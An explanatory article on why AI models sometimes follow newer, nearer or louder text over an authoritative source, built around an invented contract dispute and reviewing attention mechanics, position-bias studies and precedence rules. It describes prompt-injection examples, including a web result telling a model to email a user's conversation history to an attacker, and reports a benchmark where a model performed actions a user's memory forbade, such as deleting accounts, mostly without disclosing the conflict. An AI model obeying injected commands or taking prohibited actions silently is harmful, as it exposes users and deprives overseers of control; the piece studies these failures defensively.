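# When recent or prominent text overrides the authoritative source in AI systems

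## What the failure is and what a model is given to read

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, builds each reply from the text that the surrounding software gives it. That text often comes from several sources, which can disagree. A company policy may conflict with a chat message, a specification with the code written from it, or a contract with an email about it. Usually one source should settle the question, but models sometimes follow another, often one that is newer, closer to the end of the text, repeated more often or worded more forcefully. An agent, which is a model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, may also act on the wrong source, for example by paying an invoice or deleting a file.

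In an invented example, a supplier and a customer sign a contract in January that sets payment at 45 days after the invoice. In June, a salesperson at the supplier, who has no power to change the contract, emails the customer that payment is due in 30 days. A clerk at the customer's company asks an AI assistant how long the company has to pay. The assistant has both the contract and the email, and it answers 30 days.

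The contract here is the authoritative artefact, the document or record that should settle the question. The email is competing content, any other text in the model's input that points to a different answer or action. The answer of 30 days is a wrong override because the system followed the competing content when it should have followed the artefact.

Now suppose that in September both companies sign an amendment that sets payment at 60 days. This is supersession, the replacement of an older source by a newer one that has the authority to replace it. If the clerk asks again and the assistant still answers 45 days, it has missed an update.

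An assistant that always followed the newest text would get the amendment right and the email wrong, and one that always followed the original contract would do the reverse. To get both right, the assistant has to consider whether the newer text has the authority to replace the older one. A team that measures only wrong overrides could eliminate them by building a system that never accepts an update.

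### How a context comes together

The context is all the text a model is given for one reply. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into the model when it generates text. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles this context, runs the model's tools and stores the history.

Much of the context consists of messages, and each message has a role that records where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program such as a search engine or a database. (Elsewhere, "system prompt" usually means the application builder's instructions, which OpenAI puts in the developer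 message.) The application sets the role, and the model cannot change it. A developer can also insert assistant messages that the model did not write.

Documents enter the model's context by several routes. The harness may search an archive before the model starts and paste in whatever looks relevant. Or the agent may hold only file paths, links and stored queries, and load the documents with its tools when it needs them. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as a mixture of the two, in which an instruction file called CLAUDE.md goes in at the start and the agent searches for other files as it works. Some agents also write notes to a file outside the context, and the harness loads them later as saved memory.

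When a session approaches the limit of how much text the model can read, the harness may replace the earlier parts with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Claude Code continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT cuts very long conversations in a way that favours the newest and most relevant information, and the user may not know which parts remain.

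All this can favor one conflicting source over another before the model computes anything. If the clerk's agent read the contract in the morning and the email in the afternoon, the contract may be reduced to half a line in a summary while the email still appears in full.

Message roles also don't indicate which document governs. The contract and the email both arrive in a user message if the clerk pastes them into a question, or in tool messages if a search tool fetches them. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks roles to establish whose instructions the model should obey, but it doesn't determine which of two search results has the correct payment term.

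### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives everything it is given to read, including separate documents, as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the usual kind of language model, whether or not it was trained for chat, works by continuing such a sequence.

OpenAI's *harmony response format*, the layout for its gpt-oss models, illustrates this with a question about the weather. The sequence starts with a system message, which includes the current date. The developer's instructions come next, with a list of available tools, followed by the user's question, a line of the model's reasoning, its call to a weather tool, and the tool's result. The sequence ends with the opening of an empty assistant message, which the model continues. Each message begins with a marker, then the name of the role, then a second marker that separates this header from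 the content. The markers are tokens too, and the one that opens a message is number 200006 in the vocabulary.

*Templates for Chat Models*, an older Hugging Face guide, states that language models have no built-in special handling for roles. A model learns in training how to respond to role markers, which is why OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the format it was trained on.

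Information about a source's authority reaches the model only as tokens, like everything else it reads. This includes the fact that a contract is signed, that a file is a draft, or that the sender works in sales. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the general point that an assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction. If the harness leaves out the signature page and the file name, the model may have two paragraphs about payment and no good reason to prefer either.

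### Newer, louder and more authoritative

"Recent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A text can be near the end of the sequence, or it can have a late date. In the clerk's case, the two coincide if the harness lists the documents by date, with the June email last. But a search tool may return the email first and the contract second, which puts the older document later in the sequence. Similarly, an agent that reloads the January contract adds a second copy at the end of the context without making the contract any newer.

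Both kinds of recency have legitimate uses. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level of authority, so a user who asks for French and then for English should get English. Anthropic also notes that timestamps can be a proxy for relevance. But they are only a proxy, and the salesperson's email can't change the contract just because it is newer.

Salience is prominence that comes from repetition, emphasis, vividness or confident wording rather than from authority. Suppose the email has the heading "FINAL TERMS" in capitals and six people quote it in their replies, while the 45 days sit in clause 14.2 of a long contract. The heading and replies make the email far more salient but don't change its authority. Authority comes from facts about the world, such as who signed and who may bind the company. A text can have both, as when the parties print their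 amendment in bold.

It is well documented that the form of a text can change a model's choice even when the content stays the same. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models pairs of options in both orders. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. These figures don't measure how often form leads a model to override a signed contract, because the models are older, the study varied listing order rather than emphasis or repetition, and neither option had authority over the other.

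*PaperAsk* (2025), a benchmark of how well models find and read scientific papers, is closer to that case because the models should have relied on the paper itself. When asked to extract content from a particular paper, they repeatedly returned its abstract, which is the part that search snippets tend to show. *PaperAsk* concludes that models treat any text relevant in meaning as valid, whatever its source. That conclusion may be too strong, since a model that saw only the snippet had little else to return.

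### Two meanings of attention

An assistant that answers 30 days has paid attention to the wrong document in the everyday sense, which means only that the email determined its answer. In a transformer, the type of network these models use, "attention" is a particular calculation. For the current position, the network scores every earlier position, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what the earlier positions contain. Many components called attention heads do this in parallel in each layer, and the network then processes the results further.

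"Attention misallocation" is a fair description of the behaviour. It does not establish that the weights caused it.

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave 15 models a stream of letters and asked, for each letter, whether it matched the one a fixed number of places back. The models erred mostly on lures, which are letters that had occurred nearby but at the wrong distance. When the target was two places back, they answered "match" for a median 79% of the nearest lures, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

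Gong then examined which items received the most attention weight from the heads that matter most for the task. When models missed a true match, most of that weight was on the wrong item in only 7 to 16% of cases, depending on the distance. When models accepted a lure, a neighbouring item received more weight than the target in over 90% of cases, and that item was typically the lure itself. Even then, the model's internal activations contained the information needed for a correct answer. At distance two, a simple classifier using those activations identified a median 95% of the accepted lures as lures.

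Sharpening the weights of the leading heads raised the score by a median of only 0.05, on a scale where zero is chance and the models mostly scored between one and two at these distances. Partly erasing the letter content of the competing items raised it by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. In this task, then, the failure came mainly from competing content leaking into the decision. It is unclear how far this carries over to contracts, because the largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and no letter had more authority than any other.

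Other evidence counts against inferring causes from attention weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes experiments from 2019 in which removing words with high attention often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes ruined the result. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention on small connecting words and punctuation by 16 to 24% in models of up to 3 billion parameters. They found no effect in two models, signs of harm in a third and a mixed result in the fourth. However, they confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances.

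Attention weights may also matter. *STALE* (2026) studies the missed update, in which an agent fails to notice that something in its memory no longer holds. In two Qwen3.5 models, correct answers tended to go with relatively more attention to the newer session. The comparison used at most 20 cases per group and shows a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the extra attention caused the correct answers.

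*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that misleading context is guaranteed to have some influence, because attention weights do not encode how trustworthy a text is. The premise seems right, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion, because a transformer has further layers that could learn to discount what attention brings in. Behaviour alone will not settle such questions about mechanism. Even for the familiar tendency to overlook facts in certain positions, *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) lists three different mechanisms that researchers have proposed.

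### Failures that look similar

Several other failures can give the clerk a wrong number, and they need different fixes. They differ mostly in what the context contained.

| What the assistant had in its context | Answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (45 days) and salesperson's email (30) | 30 | Wrong override |
| Contract (45) and signed amendment (60) | 45 | Missed update |
| Contract (45) only | 35 | Invention |
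| Salesperson's email (30) only | 30 | The contract never arrived |
| Contract (45) and a forged notice from an outsider (10) | 10 | Manipulation |

An invented fact has no support in any text the model received, but it can later become competing content because the model's own replies stay in the context. Breunig, in *Managing Your Context Is the Key to Successful Agents*, calls this context poisoning. His example is a Gemini agent playing Pokémon, which could spend a long time pursuing something impossible once an invented claim about the game had got into its list of goals. Breunig uses "context clash" for contexts whose parts contradict each other. His main example is a study by Microsoft and Salesforce that split complete questions into pieces and supplied them over several messages. Scores fell by 39% on average, and the models' premature answers stayed in the context and influenced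 the final ones. If the clerk's assistant invents 35 days on Monday and repeats it on Friday with the contract in view, only Friday's error is a wrong override.

A model can also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the authoritative text. *PaperAsk* found that models kept giving the same answers about well-known papers even when the retrieved text contradicted those answers. Rearranging the documents may not help in these cases, because the answer comes from outside the context.

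If the contract never reached the model, 30 days is a reasonable answer based on the documents it did receive. The fix then belongs in the search step or in the step that shortened the conversation. To tell this case from a wrong override, a reviewer has to inspect the context that the harness actually sent, because a contract can be in the company's archive without having reached the model.

Manipulation differs in the writer's intent. The salesperson in the example was mistaken, whereas OpenAI lists among its risks an assistant that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. The two cases may look much alike in the model's input, since both involve text that has no authority and points to a different answer. But an attacker picks wording that works and changes it when it stops working, so a system's error rate on conflicts caused by honest mistakes is a poor predictor of its error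 rate under attack.

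## Deciding which source should prevail

A reviewer who calls the answer of 30 days a mistake is assuming that the contract outranks the email. That is easy to accept in the invented case because the salesperson has no power to change the contract. In a real company, one reviewer may think the email recorded a concession that the sales director had approved, while another thinks it was a slip. They can't agree on whether the assistant made an error until somebody writes a precedence rule, which states which source prevails when two conflict.

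### Writing a precedence rule

A workable rule needs four facts about each source. Standing is whether the person or body behind the source has the power to settle the question. Scope is what the source covers, such as particular customers, products or clauses. The effective date is the day the source starts to apply, which may differ from the signing date. Status is whether the source is a draft, in force or withdrawn.

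Suppose the September amendment covers invoices issued from October 1, and someone also circulated an unsigned draft in August. The records would look like this.

| Source | Standing | Scope | Effective date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January contract, 45 days | Both companies | All invoices | January 15 | In force |
| June email, 30 days | A salesperson who cannot bind the supplier | All invoices | None | Informal message |
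| August draft, 90 days | Both companies, once they sign | Invoices from October 1 | October 1 (proposed) | Draft |
| September amendment, 60 days | Both companies | Invoices from October 1 | October 1 | In force |

The rule excludes any source that lacks standing, doesn't cover the question, had not taken effect on the relevant date, or is a draft or withdrawn document. If the remaining sources disagree, the one with higher standing prevails or, if their standing is equal, the one with the later effective date.

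In June, the email lacks standing and the contract passes every check, so the answer is 45 days. For an invoice issued on October 10, the draft's status rules it out, leaving the contract and the amendment. These have equal standing, so the amendment prevails because it is later, and the answer is 60 days. An invoice issued on September 20 is outside the amendment's scope, so the answer is 45 days even if the clerk asks in October.

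Each of the four checks only removes sources, so their order doesn't change which ones remain. But the assistant has to compare dates after the checks, because if it starts with dates, it will choose the email in June.

A newer document often supersedes only part of an older one. The amendment changes the payment term in clause 14.2 but not the clauses on delivery and liability. If the company's archive marks the whole contract as superseded, the assistant may ignore terms that still bind both sides. It is therefore safer to record which clauses have been superseded.

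A later general document may also conflict with an earlier specific one. If the companies had signed an order form in March that gave 14 days for spare parts, it would be unclear whether the amendment replaced that term too. Under a legal maxim, the specific term usually survives, but the companies can avoid the question by listing in the amendment what it replaces.

A source that fails the standing check can still be useful. If the salesperson had written that both directors signed a 30-day amendment on May 30, the email still could not change the contract, but it would give the assistant a good reason to look for that amendment before answering.

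### Ranking instructions and weighing evidence

AI companies have their own precedence rules, but these mostly concern whose instructions a model should follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often give an application builder's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking system messages (here, the application builder's instructions) above user messages, and user messages above third-party content such as web pages and tool results.

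Under this hierarchy, a model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks. If a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with the higher-ranked ones or has nothing to do with them, the model should ignore it where possible and otherwise refuse.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" gives an example in which a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night, and the model searches the web. One result contains a command to email the user's conversation history to an attacker, and another contains the score, 121–105. The model should ignore the command and report the score. Both results are tool output, which ranks lowest in the hierarchy, but the correct answer comes entirely from the second result.

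So the model has to judge the command as an instruction and the score as evidence. Wallace and colleagues also trained models on tasks where the model should not follow any instructions in the lower-ranked text. In one, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text tells the model to become a greeting bot and output a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", because the order is only part of the text to be analyzed.

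The clerk's question requires the model to weigh evidence. Neither the contract nor the email instructs the assistant to do anything, so a model could follow the instruction hierarchy perfectly and still answer 30 days. Applying the hierarchy to evidence could even do harm, because an email the clerk pasted into her message would then outrank a contract a search tool fetched.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

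In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines, which are defaults that a user can override even by implication. Tool messages, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default, and OpenAI wants the assistant to ignore such content unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it. This passage is about how to find the applicable instructions, not how to establish facts, so the assistant can still use a contract fetched by a search tool as evidence.

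Delegation can be explicit, as when a user asks the assistant to follow the steps on a company wiki page, or implicit. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update to the Model Spec clarified that a model may treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to this part of the Spec, although both updates included small edits that the notes don't list.

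Under the Spec, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts the earlier one or makes it irrelevant. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, while considering how much time has passed between messages.

The rule works for instructions from one person, who may change their mind, but not for documents. The order of two search results doesn't indicate who had the power to issue them.

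OpenAI also instructs the assistant not to let lower-level text change how it interprets higher-level rules, whether that text contains a command in capitals, a moral appeal or a clever argument. A company could apply the same principle to documents, so that a heading such as "FINAL TERMS" never counts as proof of a document's standing. The standing field should come from a record such as a signature log or a list of authorized signers.

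Anthropic relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it says it mostly wants its model to weigh considerations and understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself. It still does some ranking. The model works for three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build applications, and the end users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals. Anthropic also issues narrower guidelines on particular subjects, which take priority over general helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution.

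Judgement can handle cases that no rule-writer foresaw, such as the email about a missing amendment, but it is harder to test because two reviewers may weigh the same facts differently. In any case, neither company can know who may amend a particular supplier's contracts, so the people who deploy the assistant have to supply that rule.

### Strict order or weighted score

The rule for the clerk's question puts standing strictly before date, so a later date cannot make up for a lack of standing. The alternative is to score each source on several criteria and add up the scores. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. It retrieves documents, looks for contradictions between them and resolves these before answering. For factual contradictions, a language model scores each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency (here meaning its date), relevance, specificity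 and consistency with the other documents.

Suppose the contract scores 1.0 for authority and 0.2 for recency, while the email scores 0.3 and 1.0. If these are the only two criteria, the totals depend on their weights.

| Weights (authority, recency) | Contract | Email | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Email |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.58 | Contract |

The two documents tie when authority has a weight of about 0.53. The assistant's answer to the clerk could therefore depend on a small adjustment to a setting that has nothing to do with who may change a contract.

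ConflictRAG calculates each criterion's weight from the documents' scores. For each criterion, it divides each document's score by the total to get its share p, and then computes the entropy E = −(1/ln m) Σ p ln p, where m is the number of documents. E is 1 when all documents score the same and falls as the scores spread out. Each criterion's weight is proportional to 1 − E, so a criterion counts for more when the documents differ more on it.

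For the contract and the email, E is about 0.78 for authority and 0.65 for recency. The weights are then 0.39 and 0.61, and the email scores higher, by 0.73 to 0.51. The formula favours recency here only because the two documents differ more in date than in authority. That doesn't make the date a better guide to what the customer owes. (ConflictRAG uses five criteria and ranks documents by how close they come to the best score on each, so a real run could end differently. With only these two criteria, its method produces the same winner as the simple sum.)

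Still, calculated weights did well at the task Wang and colleagues designed them for. On 200 factual conflicts where people had judged which source was right, the weights picked that source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly, 75.6% with fixed weights and 71.2% with equal weights. Authority received the largest weight on average, 0.312, and recency the second largest, 0.245. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency score may favour a wrong majority, and removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1%.

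Scoring sources makes sense when nobody has the power to settle the matter. If two websites give different heights for a mountain, neither can make its figure true, so it is reasonable to weigh one site's better reputation against the other's more recent measurement. But a salesperson either has the authority to change a contract or doesn't. An email from a salesperson without that authority cannot amend the contract at all, yet an authority score of 0.3 treats it as having almost a third of the power needed to do so.

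The weakness of a strict order is that it depends completely on the records. If the archive lists an unsigned draft as signed, no other criterion can correct the answer. A sensible compromise is to use the four checks to remove sources that cannot govern, and a score only where several credible sources remain and none has the power to decide.

### When the latest source should win

When contradictory documents concern different periods, ConflictRAG switches to ranking them by date alone. It favours the latest and notes that the information has changed. Wang and colleagues give the example of two vitamin D guidelines, one from 2010 recommending 400 IU and one from 2020 recommending 600 to 800 IU. Favouring the later guideline is right if the same health body issued both.

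But the contract and the email also have different dates. If the system labels their disagreement temporal, it will favour the email and ignore its low authority score. ConflictRAG's classifier chose the correct label (factual, temporal, opinion or no conflict) in 74.3% of cases.

The latest-source rule also fails with drafts, since the August draft is newer than the contract, and with questions about the past. An auditor who asks in October which term applied to a March invoice needs the contract, even though the amendment is the newest valid document. Wang and colleagues report 72.1% correct answers on temporal conflicts in a test set that GPT-4o helped construct, but they don't give separate results for cases where the newest document lacked authority.

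The system avoids these failures if it first removes sources that lack authority, are still drafts, or don't cover the question, and then chooses the latest remaining source in effect on the date the question concerns.

### When nobody has agreed on a ranking

Some sources have no agreed order of priority. A harness may load both saved memory, which records a user's preferences and past actions, and a skill module, which is a file of procedures written by a developer. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) uses the term "epistemic parity" for cases where two such sources conflict and nothing visible to the model ranks them. Pandey argues that always preferring the skill module would make an agent rigid, while always preferring memory would let old habits override security fixes and company policy.

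Pandey wrote 52 scenarios, 13 for each of four kinds of conflict. In a factual conflict, memory might contain an old server address for deploying software while the skill contains a new one. A procedural conflict concerns which steps to take, and a format conflict concerns how to present the result. In a permission conflict, one source forbids an action that the other requires, such as migrating a database without the user's approval.

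Each scenario combined one memory, one skill and a vague task such as "Initiate the deployment process." Pandey ran each scenario three times on each of three models under three conditions. In the baseline, the memory came after the skill, closer to the task. The second condition reversed that order. The third kept the baseline order but added a directive that the skill takes absolute precedence. Simple programs checked which source the model had followed. Of the 1,404 planned runs, 1,383 finished.

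The table gives the percentage of decided runs in which the model followed the skill, in the order baseline / swapped / directive.

| Model | Factual | Format | Procedural | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 / 69 / 41 | 39 / 21 / 65 | 48 / 76 / 36 | 77 / 95 / 92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 / 90 / 87 | 32 / 15 / 83 | 84 / 91 / 92 | 97 / 97 / 97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88 / 97 / 100 | 87 / 87 / 97 | 94 / 100 / 100 | 28 / 23 / 90 |

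Neither source consistently won. Moving the skill closer to the task increased its share in all six factual and procedural comparisons, by 6 to 28 percentage points. Most of these shifts are individually within the margin of error, but all six would be unlikely to go in the same direction by chance (p = 0.031). In format conflicts, the same move reduced the skill's share for both Llama models, and Pandey has no explanation for this.

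The directive helped the two stronger models but never produced full compliance across all four kinds of conflict. Llama-3.3-70B still followed memory in 17% of format conflicts. Pandey's abstract puts the remaining non-compliance at 3–10%, lower than some of his results. On the smallest model, the directive failed for factual and procedural conflicts.

GPT-OSS-20B's results on permission conflicts are the most worrying. At baseline, it usually declined actions that the user's memory prohibited, such as deleting accounts. With the directive, it followed the skill in 90% of runs. A developer who added the directive to settle conflicts about server addresses would also have removed a safeguard, probably without noticing.

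This is good evidence that the wording of a precedence rule can have unintended effects, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. One person wrote and reviewed all the scenarios. The models are small or old by current standards, and the texts contradict each other more clearly than real files usually do.

"Parity" also describes the model's input more accurately than it describes the organisation. In the deployment scenario, the skill includes a note that the old infrastructure is deprecated, so an engineer would conclude that the saved memory is out of date. A company could often rank the sources by deciding who owns each subject. The developer's file might govern server addresses and procedures, while the user's memory governs the style of replies, except where another program has to read the output. A ban from either source on irreversible actions could stand until someone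 with the authority to do so lifts it. Pandey favours the restrictive instruction in such cases because a person can usually recover from a delay, but often not from a deletion.

### When to ask and when to report

The models in this benchmark rarely mentioned the conflict. They stopped to ask in 5.9% of all runs and acknowledged the contradiction while proceeding in another 5.1%. In the remaining 89%, they disclosed nothing, though this figure may be somewhat high because Pandey detected disclosure by looking for particular wording. In 98.8% of the runs where the model acted through a tool, it produced no text with the tool call. A live agent would usually get another turn in which it could mention the conflict, but it would already have acted.

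The models also asked for clarification less often under the directive. GPT-OSS-20B made nearly all of these requests, 31 without the directive and 11 with it. Some of that drop is appropriate, since a clear rule removes the need to ask. But asking less is a problem when the rule is too broad, as it was for permissions.

If the precedence rule gives one answer, the assistant should use it and briefly mention any overruled source that the reader might otherwise rely on. For example, it could tell the clerk that payment is due in 45 days, and that a June email gives 30 days but comes from someone who cannot change the contract. Such notes seem to make answers more transparent with little effect on correctness. When Wang and colleagues removed the conflict notes from ConflictRAG, the transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5, while correctness changed only from 71.4% to 70.1%.

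If the rule gives no answer and the task is only to provide information, the assistant can report both sources and state what it has assumed. If it is about to pay an invoice, email a customer or delete a file, it should ask first. OpenAI recommends confirming with the user before potentially harmful actions when an instruction seems to go against the user's intent, when the user may have made a mistake, or when the instruction's source is unclear. In its example, a user asks the assistant to follow a wiki page that includes a step to turn off two-factor authentication, and the assistant checks with the user before doing anything.

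The question should go to someone with the authority to answer it. The clerk can confirm which invoice she meant but probably cannot decide whether an unsigned amendment binds the company. If nobody is available, an agent should leave the disputed step undone and record why.

OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions may train users to approve everything automatically. A precedence rule that settles routine conflicts reduces this risk, because users see fewer questions and are more likely to read each one carefully.

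## How the position of text affects which source wins

The order in which the harness lists the contract and the email can change the answer. People who build these systems often warn that "the latest text wins", which is true only for some models and some ways of arranging the text. The effect comes partly from the design of the network and partly from training.

### How attention divides its weight

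The softmax formula converts attention scores, written z, into weights:

weight of token j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The sum runs over all the tokens that the current position can read. Each score measures how well a "query" for the current position matches a "key" for the token it reads. The query and key are lists of numbers that the network learns to compute during training.

Suppose one token carries a policy and has an attention score of 4, while 100 other tokens have a score of 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the policy token receives 54.6/154.6, or about 35% of the attention weight. With 10,000 other tokens, it receives 54.6/10,054.6, or about 0.5%, because the weight is divided among more tokens while the policy token's score stays the same.

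If a competing token with a score of 5 is added, its weight is exp(5)/exp(4), or about 2.7 times the policy token's, however long the context is. Among 100 other tokens, the competitor gets 49% of the weight and the policy token gets 18%. Among 10,000, they get about 1.5% and 0.5%. In this example, extra text dilutes both sources but doesn't change which gets more weight.

The calculation shows that a long context could leave a policy with little attention weight, but not whether this happens in a trained model, because training determines the scores. If the policy token scored 8.6 instead of 4, it would again receive 35% of the weight among 10,000 tokens. A model could also learn to give irrelevant text very low scores, or to use some of its attention heads to find policies. Even a small weight may be enough if later layers amplify the information from the policy token.

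### Why early and nearby text have an advantage

These language models use a causal mask, which means they process each token using only that token and the ones before it. The central result of *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is that this mask biases a model more strongly towards early text as the number of layers grows.

A three-token example shows why. Suppose the tokens stand for the contract, the email and the clerk's question, in that order, and each token attends equally to itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the question's representation is one third contract, one third email and one third question. In the second layer, the question attends to all three again, but the email's representation is now half contract, because the email attended to the contract in the first layer. The contract therefore reaches the question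 both directly and through the other tokens, and its share of the question's representation rises to 61% after two layers and 79% after three.

Wu and colleagues proved that, in a network made only of such attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as depth increases, regardless of the text's content. The share doesn't get that high in real models, partly because of two other parts of their design.

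Positional encoding, which gives the network information about distance and order, can favour nearby tokens. A method called ALiBi subtracts a fixed amount m from a token's attention score for every position of distance. If m is 0.1, a token ten positions further back than another loses one more point, which cuts its weight by a factor of 2.7 relative to the nearer token. RoPE, a more common method, rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Under simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues found that RoPE also favours nearby tokens, but much more weakly.

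The causal mask favors earlier tokens, while the position encoding favors recent ones. For ALiBi encoding, Wu and colleagues calculated that the most influential token is roughly t/(e^m − 1) positions back, where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the penalty on distance. With 30 layers and m at 0.1, that is about 285 tokens back. Doubling the layers moves it to about 570 tokens back, while keeping 30 layers and raising m to 0.5 moves it to about 46.

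The other part is the residual connection, which adds each layer's attention output to the representation the layer received instead of replacing it, so every token keeps some of its own content. The table repeats the three-token calculation with half of each representation passing through unchanged.

| Layers | Attention only (contract / email / question) | Half passes through unchanged |
|---|---|---|
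| 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 17% / 17% / 67% |
| 2 | 61% / 28% / 11% | 32% / 24% / 44% |
| 3 | 79% / 18% / 4% | 45% / 25% / 30% |

After three layers with residual connections, the first and last tokens each have more influence than the middle one, which is the U shape researchers often find in real models.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured how much of its input each layer passes through in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used these measurements to predict how much each position influences the model's next word, then compared the predictions with the observed influence. The average error was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 puts all the influence at the wrong end. It was 0.62 when they ignored residual connections and 0.60 when they assumed that every layer passes through half of its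 input. They also changed the strength of the attention output in six models, and their calculation predicted the direction of the resulting shifts in all 24 comparisons.

That is good evidence that the network's design creates a general preference for certain positions. But Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence averaged over ordinary text, mostly in passages of 256 tokens. They leave open whether the U shape causes models to miss facts in the middle of long documents, and they did not test conflicting sources.

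Training also affects which positions a model favours. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. The networks neglected the middle only when the training examples had put the match at the beginning or the end. When matches were spread evenly over all positions, deeper networks still favoured early items.

### Lost in the middle, then and now

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Models did better when that document came first or last, an effect now named after the paper. Moving the document to the middle could lower GPT-3.5's score by more than 20 percentage points.

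Recent models do much better on tests that vary the position of the right document. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right document at five different places among 20 and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The gaps were often larger in other languages, and DeepSeek-V4's reached 6.2 in Arabic. Most models still did slightly better when the right document was near the beginning or end than when it was in the middle.

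This result can't be compared directly with the one from 2023, because the questions came from a different dataset and the other 19 documents were random, which makes them easier to dismiss than documents on the same subject. Position also still matters in other formats, such as multiple-choice questions, where GPT-5.2's score varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese depending on which letter had the right answer.

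Li and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are "nearly immune" to position. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of these, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information in the documents. Reasoning may therefore help models resolve conflicts as well as find facts, though the sample is small and comes from a single model.

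The claim of near immunity looks too strong given the results of Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They moved the task, a school maths problem, from the end of the context to the middle and filled the rest with other text, using 50 problems per condition. When that text was 64,000 tokens of other maths problems and their solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% correct to 8%. Of four newer models, three stayed within six points of their scores with the task at the end, while the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, dropped 32 points.

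The newer models did worse when the surrounding problems had no solutions. At only 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 68% and Kimi-K2.6 from 98% to 78%, even though both reasoned before answering. When Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the task at the end, all nine models scored within four points of their usual result at that length, so the models could solve the problems.

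In the five older models, 76% of the errors on problems in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% of the errors on problems at the end. This suggests that the models had often solved the wrong problem. That is closer to the clerk's case than overlooking a fact is, because other text took the place of the text that should have determined the answer. Still, a task is hard to pick out among similar unanswered problems, and some of the drop may have occurred because it was unclear which one to solve.

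The position where models do worst can depend on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a test of long-document reading in several languages, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs. But when the task asked for a missing sentence, most models did best when the sentence belonged in the middle. *MGAL* attributes this to the models relying on overlapping words and simple connectors instead of following the argument.

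Position may also matter less in ordinary document search than in controlled tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues in which the effect became marginal when it applied equally to distracting passages. Even if position has little effect on a system's average score, it could still affect a particular answer when the salesperson's email is in the favoured position.

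### When two instructions conflict

A model that can find both the contract and the email still has to choose between them. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studies this kind of choice with WhoWins, a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that can't all be followed at once. In one scenario, the model writes the body of a web response, and each instruction specifies a different style for the field names, such as snake_case or camelCase. Other scenarios concern which tool to call, where to save a file, what order to run three steps in, and whether to carry out a restricted action.

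Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model, including its position, its message role and the label above it. The instructions came from an operator's policy, a repository's configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. The policy and the configuration file were both in the system message, or in the developer message on gpt-oss.

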